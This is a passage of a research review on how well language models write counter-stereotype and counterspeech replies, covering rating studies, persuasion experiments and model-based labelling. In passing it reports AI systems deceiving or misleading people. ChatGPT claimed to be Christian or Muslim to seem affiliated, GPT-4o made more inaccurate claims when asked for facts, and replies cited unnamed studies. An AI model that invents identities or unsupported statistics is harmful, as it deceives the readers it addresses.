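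Human experts still change many of the replies that language models write. Martone and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini fact-checking articles, NGO reports, or both, along with the guidelines that each profession follows. The model wrote 324 replies to 108 hateful claims that contained misinformation. Fact-checkers and NGO workers then revised the replies where needed, leaving about 40% unchanged.

Many of the experts' changes were to style. They kept deleting phrases like "it's important to recognize", which ChatGPT had already used in 2023 in its empathetic reply about men's strength. Other changes added missing context. GPT-4o mini had correctly written that Barack Obama once expressed concern about immigration, and a fact-checker added that he did so in 2005, as a senator. The fact-checker also removed a closing sentence about immigrants' contributions to society because it went beyond what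 belongs in a fact-check.

The version that used both kinds of document also tests Fraser and colleagues' suggestion to combine strategies, because its guidelines asked for both facts and empathy. Thirty-seven people recruited online rated the revised replies from a bystander's point of view. The combined replies did about as well as the fact-checkers' version at correcting the facts (3.46 and 3.37) and about as well as the NGO version at promoting empathy for the target group (2.91 and 2.96), where the fact-checkers' version scored only 1.96. These results are encouraging for combined instructions, but experts had improved the replies before the raters saw them. Many of the claims were also about specific events, and there may be no fact-check to retrieve for a stereotype like "Women should be nice".

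### Asking for more facts

An instruction to use facts can also make a model less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran political persuasion experiments with 19 models and 76,977 UK adults. The models tried to change people's minds about issues such as healthcare and immigration, using one of eight prompts, chosen at random. One prompt only told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Another told it to present many facts and evidence, and others described strategies such as storytelling or appeals to the person's moral values.

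The prompt for facts moved people's opinions the most, by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale relative to a control group, compared with 8.3 points for the basic prompt. But it also reduced the share of accurate claims, from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5 the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

To get these figures, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify 466,769 checkable claims. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and claims scoring above 50 counted as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages, and their ratings agreed closely with the model's (correlation 0.84). This check was far larger than Fraser and colleagues could do by hand, and more demanding than asking whether something sounds right.

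When prompted for facts, GPT-4o was less accurate and also made more checkable claims, over 25 per conversation compared with fewer than ten under the other prompts. At the accuracy rates above, that is roughly nine or ten inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about two. GPT-4.5 is newer than GPT-3.5, the family that Fraser and colleagues had used, but its share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points higher.

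The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all their conditions, the number of inaccurate claims didn't predict persuasion once they controlled for the total number of claims. A model that drew its facts from good sources might therefore be just as persuasive, though they didn't test this.

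These results call for more caution about the 2023 ranking, in which empathy beat facts. One of the eight prompts asked for deep canvassing, drawing out a person's views and listening before making an argument. It is probably the closest of the eight to empathy, and it did significantly worse than the basic prompt. The comparison is loose because the prompts were tested in policy conversations that lasted nine minutes on average, while a one-sentence reply has room for at most one fact. A short reply does leave less room for doubtful claims, and whoever posts it has only one number to check.

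## Seventy-five raters judge replies to gender stereotypes

In 2024 the four researchers who ran the ChatGPT pilot published a larger study, with 75 members of the public as raters. The pilot had recommended three strategies for further testing, but Nejadgholi and colleagues tested all eleven again. They reused the prompts and the model family, GPT-3.5, but changed the stereotypes, the raters and the questions. The best-performing strategy was different from the one in the pilot.

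### Twenty stereotypes and 220 replies

The study covers twenty negative, descriptive stereotypes, ten about women and ten about men. The researchers collected well-known examples from the literature, ranked them by how common they thought each was in North America, and took the top ten for each gender.

Three of the stereotypes about women are that they lack ability in science, driving or leadership. Four concern emotion (women are irrational, hysterical, unstable or always crying), and three are that women are submissive, dependent or unassertive. Of the stereotypes about men, four are that they don't care about other people, and two are that they hide their emotions and are uneasy with intimacy. The other four are that men are aggressive, need to dominate, think only of sex and put work before family.

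The two lists differ in traits as well as gender. Statistics exist on women's science degrees and car accidents, but it is hard to think of one that would show men aren't insensitive. If replies about women are better than replies about men, the reason could be the gender or the trait.

Using each of eleven strategies against each of twenty stereotypes gave 220 replies. The researchers read them all and rejected 31 that didn't counter the stereotype or used the wrong strategy. For example, ChatGPT answered "Men are egoistic" by citing research that men and women have equal self-esteem, which has little to do with egoism. Sixteen of the 31 came from broadening exceptions, four from empathy and three from counter-facts. No other strategy had more than two replies rejected.

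ChatGPT failed at broadening exceptions in 16 of 20 attempts, so the researchers dropped that strategy, including the four replies that had worked. That left 185 replies across ten strategies.

As in the pilot, ChatGPT mostly wrote broadening universals when the prompt asked for exceptions. Nejadgholi and colleagues suspect that it was avoiding negative statements about other groups. This is plausible because every trait in this set is negative, but it can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT made the same mistake in the pilot with "Women are natural caretakers", where naming another group of natural caretakers would not have insulted anyone.

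### What the raters had to answer

The researchers recruited 37 men and 38 women in the United States through Prolific, a website that finds people for paid studies. Their average age was 40. Each person rated 30 pairs of stereotype and reply, which took about 15 minutes and paid $3. About 12 people rated each pair, half of them men and half women.

| Question | What the instructions asked raters to consider | Possible answers |
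|---|---|---|
| "Could someone feel offended by the counter-stereotype?" | Whether they could imagine any reader feeling hurt or insulted, or wanting to leave the conversation | Yes, no |
| "Is the counter-stereotype implausible?" | Whether anyone would dismiss it as unbelievable, untrue or misleading | Yes, no |
| "How effectively could the counter-stereotype challenge gender stereotypes on social media", with Reddit and Twitter as examples | Whether it could improve the beliefs of the person who wrote the stereotype or of anyone reading the exchange | Very, somewhat or not very effectively |

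For the third question, "very effectively" counts as 1, "somewhat effectively" as 0 and "not very effectively" as −1. A reply's score is the average of its ratings. If five of twelve raters choose "very", four "somewhat" and three "not very", the score is (5 − 3) ÷ 12, or about 0.17.

Zero means "somewhat effective", so a strategy with an average of −0.2 falls between "somewhat" and "not very" effective. Raters had no way to report that a reply would make matters worse, so a negative score doesn't indicate harm. The average also hides disagreement, because twelve ratings of "somewhat effective" produce the same zero as a mix of positive and negative ratings that cancel out.

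Twelve ratings give only a rough score for a single reply. If the answers split evenly among the three options, the margin of error is almost half a point in either direction. A whole strategy has up to 240 ratings, which reduces the margin to about 0.1, or somewhat more after accounting for people who rate everything harshly.

### Offence and disbelief

None of the 185 replies contained an open insult, but on average 35.8% of the people who rated a reply thought it could offend someone. For 35 replies, more than half of the raters thought so. Nejadgholi and colleagues found these numbers surprisingly high, given the effort that had gone into keeping ChatGPT inoffensive.

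The question itself is surely part of the reason. Raters who saw nothing wrong with a reply still had to answer yes if they could imagine one person who would, and it is easy to imagine a Reddit user who would want to leave the conversation. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023) separates people's own offence from "vicarious" offence, their judgement of what would offend others. Nejadgholi and colleagues asked only about vicarious offence, so the 35.8% is not an estimate of how many readers would take offence.

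The question also leaves open who that someone is. A man who thinks women can't drive may resent a stranger who calls this a stereotype, and some people would take his resentment as a sign that the reply worked. A joke that mocks women is a different problem, but the answer is recorded as yes in both cases.

The wording can't explain everything, though, because the question about plausibility also asked about "anyone", and an average of only 16.7% of raters said yes to it. Just six replies got a yes from more than half of raters. People apparently found it much easier to imagine that a reply would offend someone than that someone would disbelieve it.

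Raters also reacted very differently to similar replies written with the same strategy, so the strategy alone is not enough to predict whether a reply will offend. When told to emphasise positive qualities, ChatGPT called women strong, resilient and capable leaders "who can handle their emotions without shedding a tear", and most raters thought this could offend someone. Another reply to the same instruction called women "intelligent, intuitive, and capable decision-makers" with both emotional intelligence and logic, and no rater thought it could offend anyone. The remark about tears implies that crying is a weakness, so it insults women who cry.

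Humour drew the most complaints. In answer to the stereotype that men need to be dominant, ChatGPT told a joke about a husband who couldn't fold a fitted sheet and concluded that "dominance is not in his DNA". Like the joke about women and IKEA furniture in the pilot study, it replaces one stereotype with another.

The 35.8% is a share of raters, so it is not directly comparable to the pilot's finding that over a third of the jokes were potentially offensive. The closer equivalent in the larger study is the 19% of all replies that a majority thought could offend.

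The three ratings were only loosely related. Raters were more likely to find a reply potentially offensive if they also found it implausible, with a correlation of 0.32, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Effectiveness had a correlation of −0.21 with offensiveness and −0.29 with implausibility. Squaring these correlations shows that effectiveness shared about 4% of its variation with offensiveness and about 8% with implausibility. So raters often thought a reply could be both potentially offensive and effective.

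### Facts and universals on top

Counter-facts and broadening universals scored highest for effectiveness. Emphasising positive qualities and warning of consequences scored slightly above zero. The other six strategies scored below zero, with humour clearly last.

Even selected replies under the two top strategies were, on average, closer to "somewhat effective" than to "very effective". For their later experiment on readers' bias, Kiritchenko and colleagues picked five stereotypes about women for which the raters had found the replies under both strategies plausible and inoffensive. The five counter-facts averaged 0.35 and the five broadening universals 0.13. A reply scores roughly 0.35 if six raters choose "very effectively", four "somewhat" and two "not very".

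Some of the replies are also odd on a second reading. The universal for "Women are bad at science" is an objection to the idea that people who struggle with science "are inherently bad at it", which is a different stereotype. Three of the five counter-facts refer to "studies" or "research" without naming any, and the other two give percentages without a source. Kiritchenko and colleagues note that they didn't check whether the claims were true. The raters therefore liked text that sounds factual, and the pilot had already shown how unreliable ChatGPT's facts could be.

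### Differences by target and by rater

Nejadgholi and colleagues compared the scores in two ways. The middle column of the table shows how much higher replies to stereotypes about women scored than replies to stereotypes about men. The last column shows how much higher women scored the replies than men did.

| Strategy | Stereotypes about women minus stereotypes about men | Female raters minus male raters |
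|---|---|---|
| Counter-facts | 0.30*** | 0.05 |
| Counter-examples | 0.26** | −0.04 |
| Warning of consequences | 0.20** | 0.05 |
| Critical questions | 0.17 | 0.22** |
| Humour | −0.04 | −0.24** |
| Broadening universals | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Perspective-taking | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Denouncement | −0.14* | 0.26*** |
| Emphasising positive qualities | −0.14 | −0.03 |
| Empathy for the speaker | −0.17* | 0.05 |

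One asterisk means p < 0.1, two mean p < 0.05 and three mean p < 0.01. A p-value below 0.1 means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large less than one time in ten.

That threshold is looser than the usual 0.05, and the table contains twenty comparisons. If there were no real differences, about two of the twenty would still get an asterisk by chance. Eight did, so most of them are probably real, but we can't tell which ones are not. The two results with a single asterisk, for denouncement and empathy by target, are the most doubtful. The other six are significant at the 0.05 level, where chance would produce about one.

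Counter-facts have the largest gap in the table, at 0.30. A gap of that size would appear if 30 out of every 100 raters moved up one step, say from "somewhat" to "very effectively", when the stereotype was about women. Nejadgholi and colleagues call counter-facts and broadening universals "the most robust approaches". That description fits broadening universals, whose ratings hardly varied with the target or the rater. Counter-facts had a high average rating, but it depended on the target more than any other strategy's did.

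The researchers also conclude that praise works better for stereotypes about men, but the difference of −0.14 is not marked as statistically significant, so it is a weak basis for advice.

Men and women mostly agreed. The average gap between their scores was 0.10, compared with 0.15 between the two targets. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.08 with about 120 ratings on each side. Men and women differed most on three strategies. Women gave higher scores to denouncement and critical questions, and men disliked humour less.

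Women gave perspective-taking and counter-examples higher scores when the stereotype was about women, and men did so when it was about men. This may be because people appreciate a reply more when it asks others to see their side. The differences cancel out in the average, so the last column shows almost no difference between men and women.

Nejadgholi and colleagues argue that their raters' biases "are likely to affect all the strategies uniformly", which would leave comparisons between strategies valid. But their results suggest that women like denouncement more than men do and humour less, so a panel with a different mix of men and women could rank some strategies differently.

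### How ChatGPT defended women and men

The gap for counter-facts could come from the replies themselves. Nejadgholi and colleagues read them and found that ChatGPT often defended the two genders differently.

The clearest examples are pairs of replies written under the same instruction. Asked to counter "Women are irrational" with facts, ChatGPT wrote that men and women make decisions with similar levels of emotion and rational thought. Asked to do the same for "Men don't care for others", it wrote that men are "more likely than women to donate to charity and volunteer their time". Only the second reply favors one gender, and it more or less turns the accusation against women.

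ChatGPT did the same with "Men are uncomfortable with intimacy", claiming that men report more intimacy than women do. Both replies cite a named organisation for the finding but give no date or figure. Female raters found counter-facts about men offensive or implausible much more often than counter-facts about women, and more often than male raters found either kind. Their reaction makes sense if these replies compare women unfavourably with men, though some may simply have doubted the claims.

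Replies can also compare women favorably with men. In response to "Women do not drive well", one reply that Kiritchenko and colleagues reprint says that women have fewer accidents and traffic violations than men. The raters found this reply inoffensive and plausible. A comparison with the other gender may be easier to accept when it matches what people already believe, and many people have heard that young men pay more for car insurance.

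The warnings also differed in how specific they were. ChatGPT wrote that spreading the stereotype that women are irrational may lead others to underestimate and undervalue women, which holds back progress and equality. Its warning about "Men are aggressive" mentioned only "harmful generalizations and discrimination", which could apply to any stereotype and doesn't specify who would suffer or how. The researchers could easily have filled this gap from their own introduction, which cites work linking masculine stereotypes to poor mental health, substance abuse and a reluctance among male victims of violence to seek help.

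Nejadgholi and colleagues attribute the difference to public debate. People have long argued about stereotypes of women, so a model's training data contains many rebuttals to them, but they discuss stereotypes of men less often. This would explain why ChatGPT named specific harms for stereotypes of women but not for those of men.

The traits could also explain the difference between the replies. A reputation for irrationality can obviously lead to being underestimated at work, while the consequences of a reputation for aggression are less obvious, whatever the person's gender. The researchers never gave ChatGPT the same trait for both genders. They describe their reading of the replies as qualitative and don't count how many were vague or shifted the blame, so the quoted pairs may show a sharper contrast than most.

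A fairer test would swap the genders and keep everything else the same. ChatGPT would answer "Men are irrational" and "Women are aggressive" many times each under the same instructions, and raters who couldn't see the gender would judge how specific each reply was. If replies about men were still vaguer, the trait could not be the reason for the difference.

### Newer models and gender

No one seems to have run this test on newer models, but related studies have tested whether models treat men and women alike. In *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues (2025) asked eight models whether they agreed with sexist and anti-sexist statements in German. Their sexism score counts the sexist statements a model accepts and the anti-sexist ones it rejects. Scores were low, at most 8%, but seven of the eight models scored higher for statements about men than for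 statements about women.

The breakdown is more interesting than the total because an anti-sexist statement is close to a counter-stereotype. Claude 3 Haiku accepted none of the sexist statements about men, but it rejected 11% of the anti-sexist statements about men and none of those about women. Five other models rejected between 12% and 19% of the anti-sexist statements about men, so avoiding insults to men apparently did not ensure that a model would defend them. GPT-4o mini, the newest model related to ChatGPT in the test, rejected no anti-sexist statements about either gender.

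Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, came closer to testing the swap. They wrote 1,298 scenarios in which a narrator admits to bad behaviour and asks for an opinion, then gave each one to ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, once with a male narrator and once with a female narrator. In conflicts between partners, the replies put the full blame on male narrators more often, by an average of 23 percentage points, and showed them less sympathy. In public conflicts, where only the narrator's gender changed, the gap in blame was about 6 points. Gemini 3 Pro scored all the replies, including its own, so any bias it had could have affected the measurements.

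Other recent results are less uniform. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) asked ten models, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether it would be acceptable to abuse a man, or a woman, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. GPT-5.5 averaged 6.10 for a man and 1.04 for a woman, while DeepSeek V4-Flash always answered 7 for both and Llama 4 Scout always answered 1 for both. When the models had to guess a child's gender from a stereotyped phrase, two attributed "masculine" phrases to girls more often than "feminine" phrases to boys, three did the opposite, and five showed no clear difference.

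Writing a counter-stereotype differs from blaming a narrator or answering a dilemma, but the results make it unsafe to assume either that newer models have outgrown the problem or that they all share it. Anyone who wants to use a particular model to write counter-stereotypes would have to test it.

### Why the two rankings disagree

The new ranking has more in common with the pilot's than their top places suggest, even though it looks like a reversal.

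| Strategy | Four researchers, 2023 | Seventy-five raters, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of consequences | Top three | Slightly positive |
| Empathy for the speaker | Top three | Negative |
| Denouncement | Top three | Negative |
| Counter-facts | Slightly better than "OK" | Top two |
| Broadening universals | Slightly better than "OK" | Top two |
| Critical questions | Slightly better than "OK" | Negative |
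| Perspective-taking | Slightly better than "OK" | Negative |
| Emphasising positive qualities | Slightly below "OK" | Slightly positive |
| Broadening exceptions | Slightly below "OK" | Not rated |
| Counter-examples | Poor | Negative |
| Humour | Poor | Lowest |

Humour and counter-examples did badly both times. Counter-facts, broadening universals and warnings scored above zero both times. Empathy and denouncement changed the most, falling from the top three to below zero.

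The change in raters could explain why scores fell, since the pilot's four raters were all women and all researchers. In the 2024 data, women scored denouncement 0.26 higher than men did, so a panel of women alone would have scored it about 0.13 higher than the mixed panel. That could account for some of its fall. For empathy, the same calculation gives a difference of less than 0.03, so gender can't explain why its score fell.

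The effect of expertise is harder to assess because the 2024 study had no group of experts to compare with the public. People who study stereotypes may care more than others about naming them, and may be more patient with a reply that starts by sympathising with the speaker.

The stereotypes also changed. The pilot's raters had liked empathy better against positive stereotypes than negative ones, and both empathy and denouncement better against prescriptive ones. The larger study had no positive or prescriptive stereotypes, so it included nothing like "Men should never cry", which a statistic doesn't address. Judging by the pilot, the new set should have hurt empathy and denouncement and helped counter-facts, which is what happened. The change in stereotypes is probably the best single explanation, although the pilot's evidence on prescriptive stereotypes came from only three sentences.

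Differences in filtering explain less. The pilot screened out offensive and unbelievable replies before the effectiveness rating, whereas in 2024 the researchers removed only those that used the wrong strategy or missed the stereotype. This difference may have pulled humour down. It can't explain why counter-facts rose, because keeping implausible facts should have lowered their score. It also explains little about empathy or denouncement, since the pilot's raters found potentially offensive replies only among the jokes.

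This explanation is the easiest to check. Nejadgholi and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could remove the 35 replies that most raters found potentially offensive and the six that most found implausible, then rank the strategies again.

The question about effectiveness also changed. The pilot's raters imagined themselves as bystanders and judged whether a reply was "one of the best possible responses". The 2024 raters judged whether a reply could influence anyone's beliefs, including those of the person who wrote the stereotype. The newer wording may well have lowered the score for denouncements, since a denouncement can be the right thing to say without persuading anyone. But the same wording should have helped empathy and perspective-taking, which address the speaker directly, and neither did well.

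Nejadgholi and colleagues suggest that empathy and perspective-taking may seem insincere or patronising when a machine produces them. This is possible, but they asked participants to imagine seeing the exchange on social media, where such a reply would normally come from a person. They also didn't compare replies with and without an AI label, so the suggestion is untested.

A smaller difference is that participants first read instructions defining a counter-stereotype with three examples: giving facts, giving counter-examples, and asking how the speaker would feel as a member of the group. The instructions also showed a sample reply, the pilot's empathetic answer to "Women are natural caretakers". This could have made some strategies seem more normal than others. If so, it did not keep counter-examples, perspective-taking or empathy from ending up below zero.

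Earlier studies support at least the finding on broadening universals. Kiritchenko and colleagues, summarizing those studies, report that Allaway's raters put broadening universals among the most effective strategies and that Mun's raters found them the most convincing. The strategies in those studies don't exactly match the new ones, and neither study tested a strategy called counter-facts, so the evidence for counter-facts depends much more on Nejadgholi and colleagues alone.

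The raters, the stereotypes and the question all changed between the two studies, so the results don't show how much each contributed to empathy's fall. A small experiment could begin to separate them by having members of the public rate the pilot's original replies using the 2024 questions. If empathy returned to the top, the choice of stereotypes would be the likely cause of its fall. If empathy still did badly, the raters or the wording would be the more likely cause, and a second group could rate the same replies using the pilot's question to help tell those two apart.

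## What models write with and without a named strategy

Both rankings compare replies that ChatGPT wrote when told which strategy to use. Judging the effect of that instruction also requires knowing what a model writes without it. In 2023, Mun and colleagues asked two models to answer prejudiced posts but named no strategy. GPT-4 denounced far more often than people do and gave fewer counter-examples than people who had changed someone's mind. In 2026, Martone and colleagues still listed generic denouncing among the known weaknesses of language models, citing this study. But the measurements behind the finding are less reliable than the figures suggest, and in later studies the tendency to denounce ranged from strong to barely visible.

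### A formula for answering generics

Like Allaway and colleagues, Mun and colleagues split a stereotype into three parts: GROUP + relation + QUALITY. The relation is usually "are" or a verb of inability, such as "can't".

Most of the six strategies replace one part of the stereotype and keep the rest. Alt(GROUP) stands for a comparable group. In "Women are shallow", the alternative to "women" is "men", because the group is defined by gender. Alt(QUALITY) stands for a different trait relevant to the accusation.

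| Strategy | Formula | Statement against "Women are shallow", paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Other groups (ALT-GRP) | Alt(GROUP) + relation + QUALITY | Many men can be shallow too |
| Other qualities (ALT-QUAL) | GROUP + relation + Alt(QUALITY) | Many women are intelligent and profound |
| Counter-examples (CNTR-EXS) | x + relation + Alt(QUALITY), or x + not relation + QUALITY | Many women are profound, including philosophers, scientists and writers |
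| Outside causes (EXTERNAL) | None | A history of sexism has kept this false belief alive |
| Broadening (BROAD) | All people + relation + QUALITY or Alt(QUALITY) | Women have all sorts of personalities, like any other group |
| Denouncement (GEN-DEN) | None | This is an inaccurate and needlessly hurtful generalisation |

In the formula for counter-examples, x is an individual or a precisely defined subgroup. "My gay friends" qualifies, but "most Muslims" is too vague.

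### Sixty statements by experts

To learn which strategies people find convincing, the researchers wrote 60 statements, one per strategy for each of ten common stereotypes about ten groups. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw a post, the stereotype behind it and the six statements in random order. They then chose the most convincing statement and the second most convincing.

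Broadening got the most first choices and denouncement the fewest. When the researchers added the second choices, "other qualities" ranked first, ahead of broadening, counter-examples and outside causes. Workers picked "other qualities" about twice as often as "other groups".

Overlap between the statements could explain much of denouncement's last place. In the examples that Mun and colleagues print, the other five statements also begin by calling the stereotype inaccurate, so they already contain a mild denouncement. The denouncement statement adds only that the generalisation is hurtful, so workers lost almost nothing by choosing another. Allaway's statements all shared an opening with the same effect.

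The instructions may also have influenced the workers' choices. They asked workers to play "an online content moderator and fact-checker", a role that gives them reason to prefer a statement with some content. Each strategy had only one statement per stereotype, so a clumsy sentence could also lead workers to reject a good strategy. No worker chose broadening against the stereotype about feminists, although broadening was the most popular strategy overall.

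### GPT-4 and Alpaca against two kinds of human reply

The larger part of the study compares models with people. The human replies come from two collections that have little in common.

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. If a comment changes someone's view, they can award it a delta (Δ). Mun and colleagues gathered 5,191 comments, some with a delta and some without, on 1,586 posts that express a stereotype.

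The other is Multitarget-CONAN, a corpus of short replies to hateful messages, from which they used 1,000. A language model drafted replies and NGO workers reviewed and edited them, so the corpus isn't purely human-written.

The researchers then had GPT-4 and Alpaca, a small model from Stanford, write replies. They prompted GPT-4 with "How should I respond to a post that says", followed by the post, and told it in a separate instruction that it was helping people respond to "harmful posts online". They named no strategy, but they did tell GPT-4 that the post was harmful, which nobody had told the Reddit commenters. Calling a post harmful is already part of denouncing it.

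GPT-4 also labelled all the replies, marking each of the six strategies as present or absent. One reply can therefore count under several.

| Replies | Denouncement | Counter-examples | Strategies per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments with a delta | 32.6% | 43.6% | 3.56 (all comments) |
| GPT-4, same forum | 55.6% | 31.5% | 4.05 |
| Alpaca, same forum | 32.3% | 11.4% | 2.30 |
| Multitarget-CONAN | 48.3% | 12.6% | 1.87 |
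| GPT-4, same corpus | 96.9% | More than 12.6% | 4.24 |

On the corpus, GPT-4 used each of the six strategies more often than the edited human replies did, and it used more than twice as many strategies per reply. Denouncement made up about 23% of the strategies GPT-4 used, compared with 26% in the human replies. So denouncement appeared in nearly all of GPT-4's replies mainly because GPT-4 put nearly every strategy in each reply.

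Length probably explains a lot of this. Replies in the corpus average about 25 words, and Mun and colleagues set no comparable limit for GPT-4. Several sentences are enough to condemn the stereotype, praise the group and call for respect, but 25 words are usually too few to do all three.

On Reddit, where people also write at length, denouncement still made up about 14% of both GPT-4's and Alpaca's strategies, compared with 9% of people's. Alpaca denounced no more often than people did, but its share was higher because it used fewer strategies overall.

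The shortage of counter-examples appears only on Reddit, where it is large, especially for Alpaca. But many of the human examples there came from the commenters' own lives. One post claimed that gay men can't sustain a committed relationship. A commenter won a delta by mentioning two close gay friends in long monogamous relationships. Another, who was gay and had been with the same partner for 17 years, did not. GPT-4 answered that preferences vary, objected that the post's 98% figure had no data behind it, and asked for respect for everyone's choices. It has no personal experiences like the commenters' to cite, and inventing some would be worse than leaving them out.

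GPT-4 found denouncement less often in comments with a delta (32.6%) than in those without (36.1%), and broadening more often (68.8% versus 64.1%). These differences are statistically significant but small, and they hint at which strategies persuade people. The forum attracts people who have asked for a counter-argument, so an accusation may annoy them more than it would annoy a bystander.

### GPT-4 as a judge of denouncement

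All these percentages depend on GPT-4's labels. Mun and colleagues compared those labels with labels that three of the researchers had assigned by hand to 200 randomly chosen replies, 100 from each collection. They scored GPT-4 with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of real cases it finds.

| Strategy | GPT-4's F1 | F1 for always answering "no" |
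|---|---|---|
| Counter-examples | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Outside causes | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Other qualities | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Other groups | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Broadening | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Denouncement | 0.46 | 0.44 |

GPT-4 was worst at identifying denouncements, the strategy that produced the main result, and did hardly better than a program that never finds one. It was best at identifying counter-examples, so the gap for those is easier to trust.

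GPT-4 also seems to have found too many denouncements. It found one in 34.3% of all the Reddit comments and 48.3% of the corpus replies, whereas the researchers found one in about a fifth of the test replies, judging by the scores for always giving the same answer.

Errors like these would matter less if they affected people's replies and GPT-4's equally, but they probably didn't. On the test set, GPT-4's accuracy, averaged over replies with and without a denouncement, was 57%, and guessing would get 50%. If its error rates were the same for all writers, the share of replies it labelled as denouncing would differ by only about 14 percentage points between a set that all denounce and a set that never do. Allowing for the small test set, that gap might reach 30 points. On the corpus, the gap between GPT-4's replies and people's was almost 49 points.

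GPT-4 must therefore have labelled its own replies differently from people's. A harmless explanation is that models denounce in stock phrases, such as "harmful stereotypes", that are easy to spot. A worse possibility is that GPT-4 counted any polite plea for respect as a denouncement. The test replies came from the two human collections, so they can't show which explanation is correct.

Other attempts at automatic labelling have had similar trouble. *CrowdCounter* (Saha, Datta and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on replies that people had sorted into six types. GPT-4 identified about two thirds of the types present, but only 38% of its labels were right. But *Effectiveness of Counter-Speech against Abusive Content* (2025) cites Poudhar and colleagues, who got promising accuracy from a model given one example.

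Checking one model's labels against another's doesn't help much, because models can share a mistake. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) compared models with experts on a related task, judging how good a reply is. When judging coherence, two models reached a kappa of 0.76 with each other, but neither got above 0.21 with the experts, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

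### The default in other studies

In *Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias* (2025), Lin, Feng and colleagues collected 853 offensive Twitter comments about news articles, each with a human reply, and had GPT-4 and other models answer the same comments. Human workers then sorted the human replies and the replies GPT-4 wrote from a plain prompt into nine strategies.

| Strategy | Human replies | GPT-4 |
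|---|---|---|
| Kind or polite tone | 12.9% | 20.2% |
| Exposing hypocrisy | 18.1% | 16.1% |
| Facts | 10.0% | 13.7% |
| Denouncement | 10.0% | 12.6% |
| Humour and sarcasm | 16.8% | 8.6% |
| Warnings | 3.5% | 7.9% |
| Hostility | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Questions | 8.9% | 3.3% |

GPT-4 denounced only slightly more than people did, but it was noticeably polite and rarely joked or asked questions. In one reply that Lin and colleagues print, an unnamed model given the plain prompt writes to an upset commenter that "we can learn a lot from each other when we communicate effectively", which is generic enough to answer almost any online comment.

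The workers often disagreed about which strategy a reply used (kappa = 0.35), but human labels are still a better check on GPT-4's replies than labels from GPT-4 itself.

Saha, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) provide a third estimate in *On Zero-Shot Counterspeech Generation by LLMs*. They gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, hateful messages from four collections, and a classifier trained on human counterspeech assigned each reply to a single type. For Multitarget-CONAN, the classifier labeled 22% of ChatGPT's replies as denouncing and 75% as facts. Mun and colleagues counted denouncement in 96.9% of GPT-4's replies on the same corpus.

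The models and prompts differ, but most of this enormous gap probably comes from the counting. A reply that calls a claim harmful and then argues against it is a denouncement in Mun's data, whereas a classifier that must pick one type may well pick facts. (The label refers to style. Saha and colleagues point out that it doesn't mean the statements are true.)

The tendency to denounce also depends on the message, so one percentage cannot describe a model's default. Without further instructions, the share of denouncing replies ranged from 9% for messages from the social network Gab to 64% for CONAN, a collection of anti-Muslim messages. Mun and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4 denounced more when the stereotype concerned religion, race or appearance.

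### Choosing the opening words

Saha and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards particular types of counterspeech. Their "prompting strategies" supply the first few words of the reply, on the theory that a reply beginning "Please do not say" will become a denouncement. None of the prompts names a counterspeech strategy.

They produced these openings in three ways:

- Two of the researchers read human replies of each type and wrote two or three suitable openings by hand.
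- A program collected the first four words of the human replies and kept the five most common openings for each type.
- Another program grouped replies of each type by meaning and took the first four words of the most typical replies in the ten largest groups.

The three older models in the study, GPT-2, DialoGPT and FlanT5, continued the text, while ChatGPT was told to start its reply with the given words. The table shows the share of ChatGPT's replies that the classifier assigned to the intended type, both with no opening and with the method named in the heading. Affiliation means claiming something in common with the other person or the target group.

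| Collection | Denouncing: none → handwritten | Facts: none → handwritten | Affiliation: none → most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multitarget-CONAN | 22% → 40% | 75% → 81% | 2% → 51% |
| CONAN | 64% → 39% | 28% → 93% | 4% → 52% |
| Reddit | 39% → 60% | 44% → 75% | 7% → 54% |
| Gab | 9% → 71% | 88% → 62% | 2% → 52% |

Openings clearly changed what ChatGPT wrote, though not always in the intended direction. On CONAN, the openings meant to produce denouncements made them rarer, and on Gab, the openings meant to produce facts made facts rarer.

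Affiliation shows the most consistent gain, but the method is hard to recommend because ChatGPT produced affiliation by claiming to be someone it isn't, with openings such as "I am a christian" and "I also belong". Fraser and colleagues had already advised against this. ChatGPT did the same in a supposedly factual reply to a message that women should not be allowed to vote. The reply began "I am a Muslim and in our faith" and went on to say that Islam values both sexes equally.

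At most 2% of ChatGPT's replies were classified as humour and 1% as questions. The result for questions is odd, because a reply that starts with "Are you aware of" is almost always a question, and the classifier had recognised human questions nearly perfectly. Perhaps ChatGPT did not use the openings, or wrote a question followed by two sentences of argument, which led the classifier to label the reply as another type. ChatGPT readily wrote critical questions when Fraser and colleagues asked for them directly, so the low figure shouldn't count as evidence that it can't.

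DialoGPT, a much weaker model, did far better at humour by this measure, scoring 46% to 75% for handwritten openings. One reply counted as a success begins "This is funny" and continues with an incoherent remark about Donald Trump, so a reply can match the type without being usable.

### Asking for a role or a feeling

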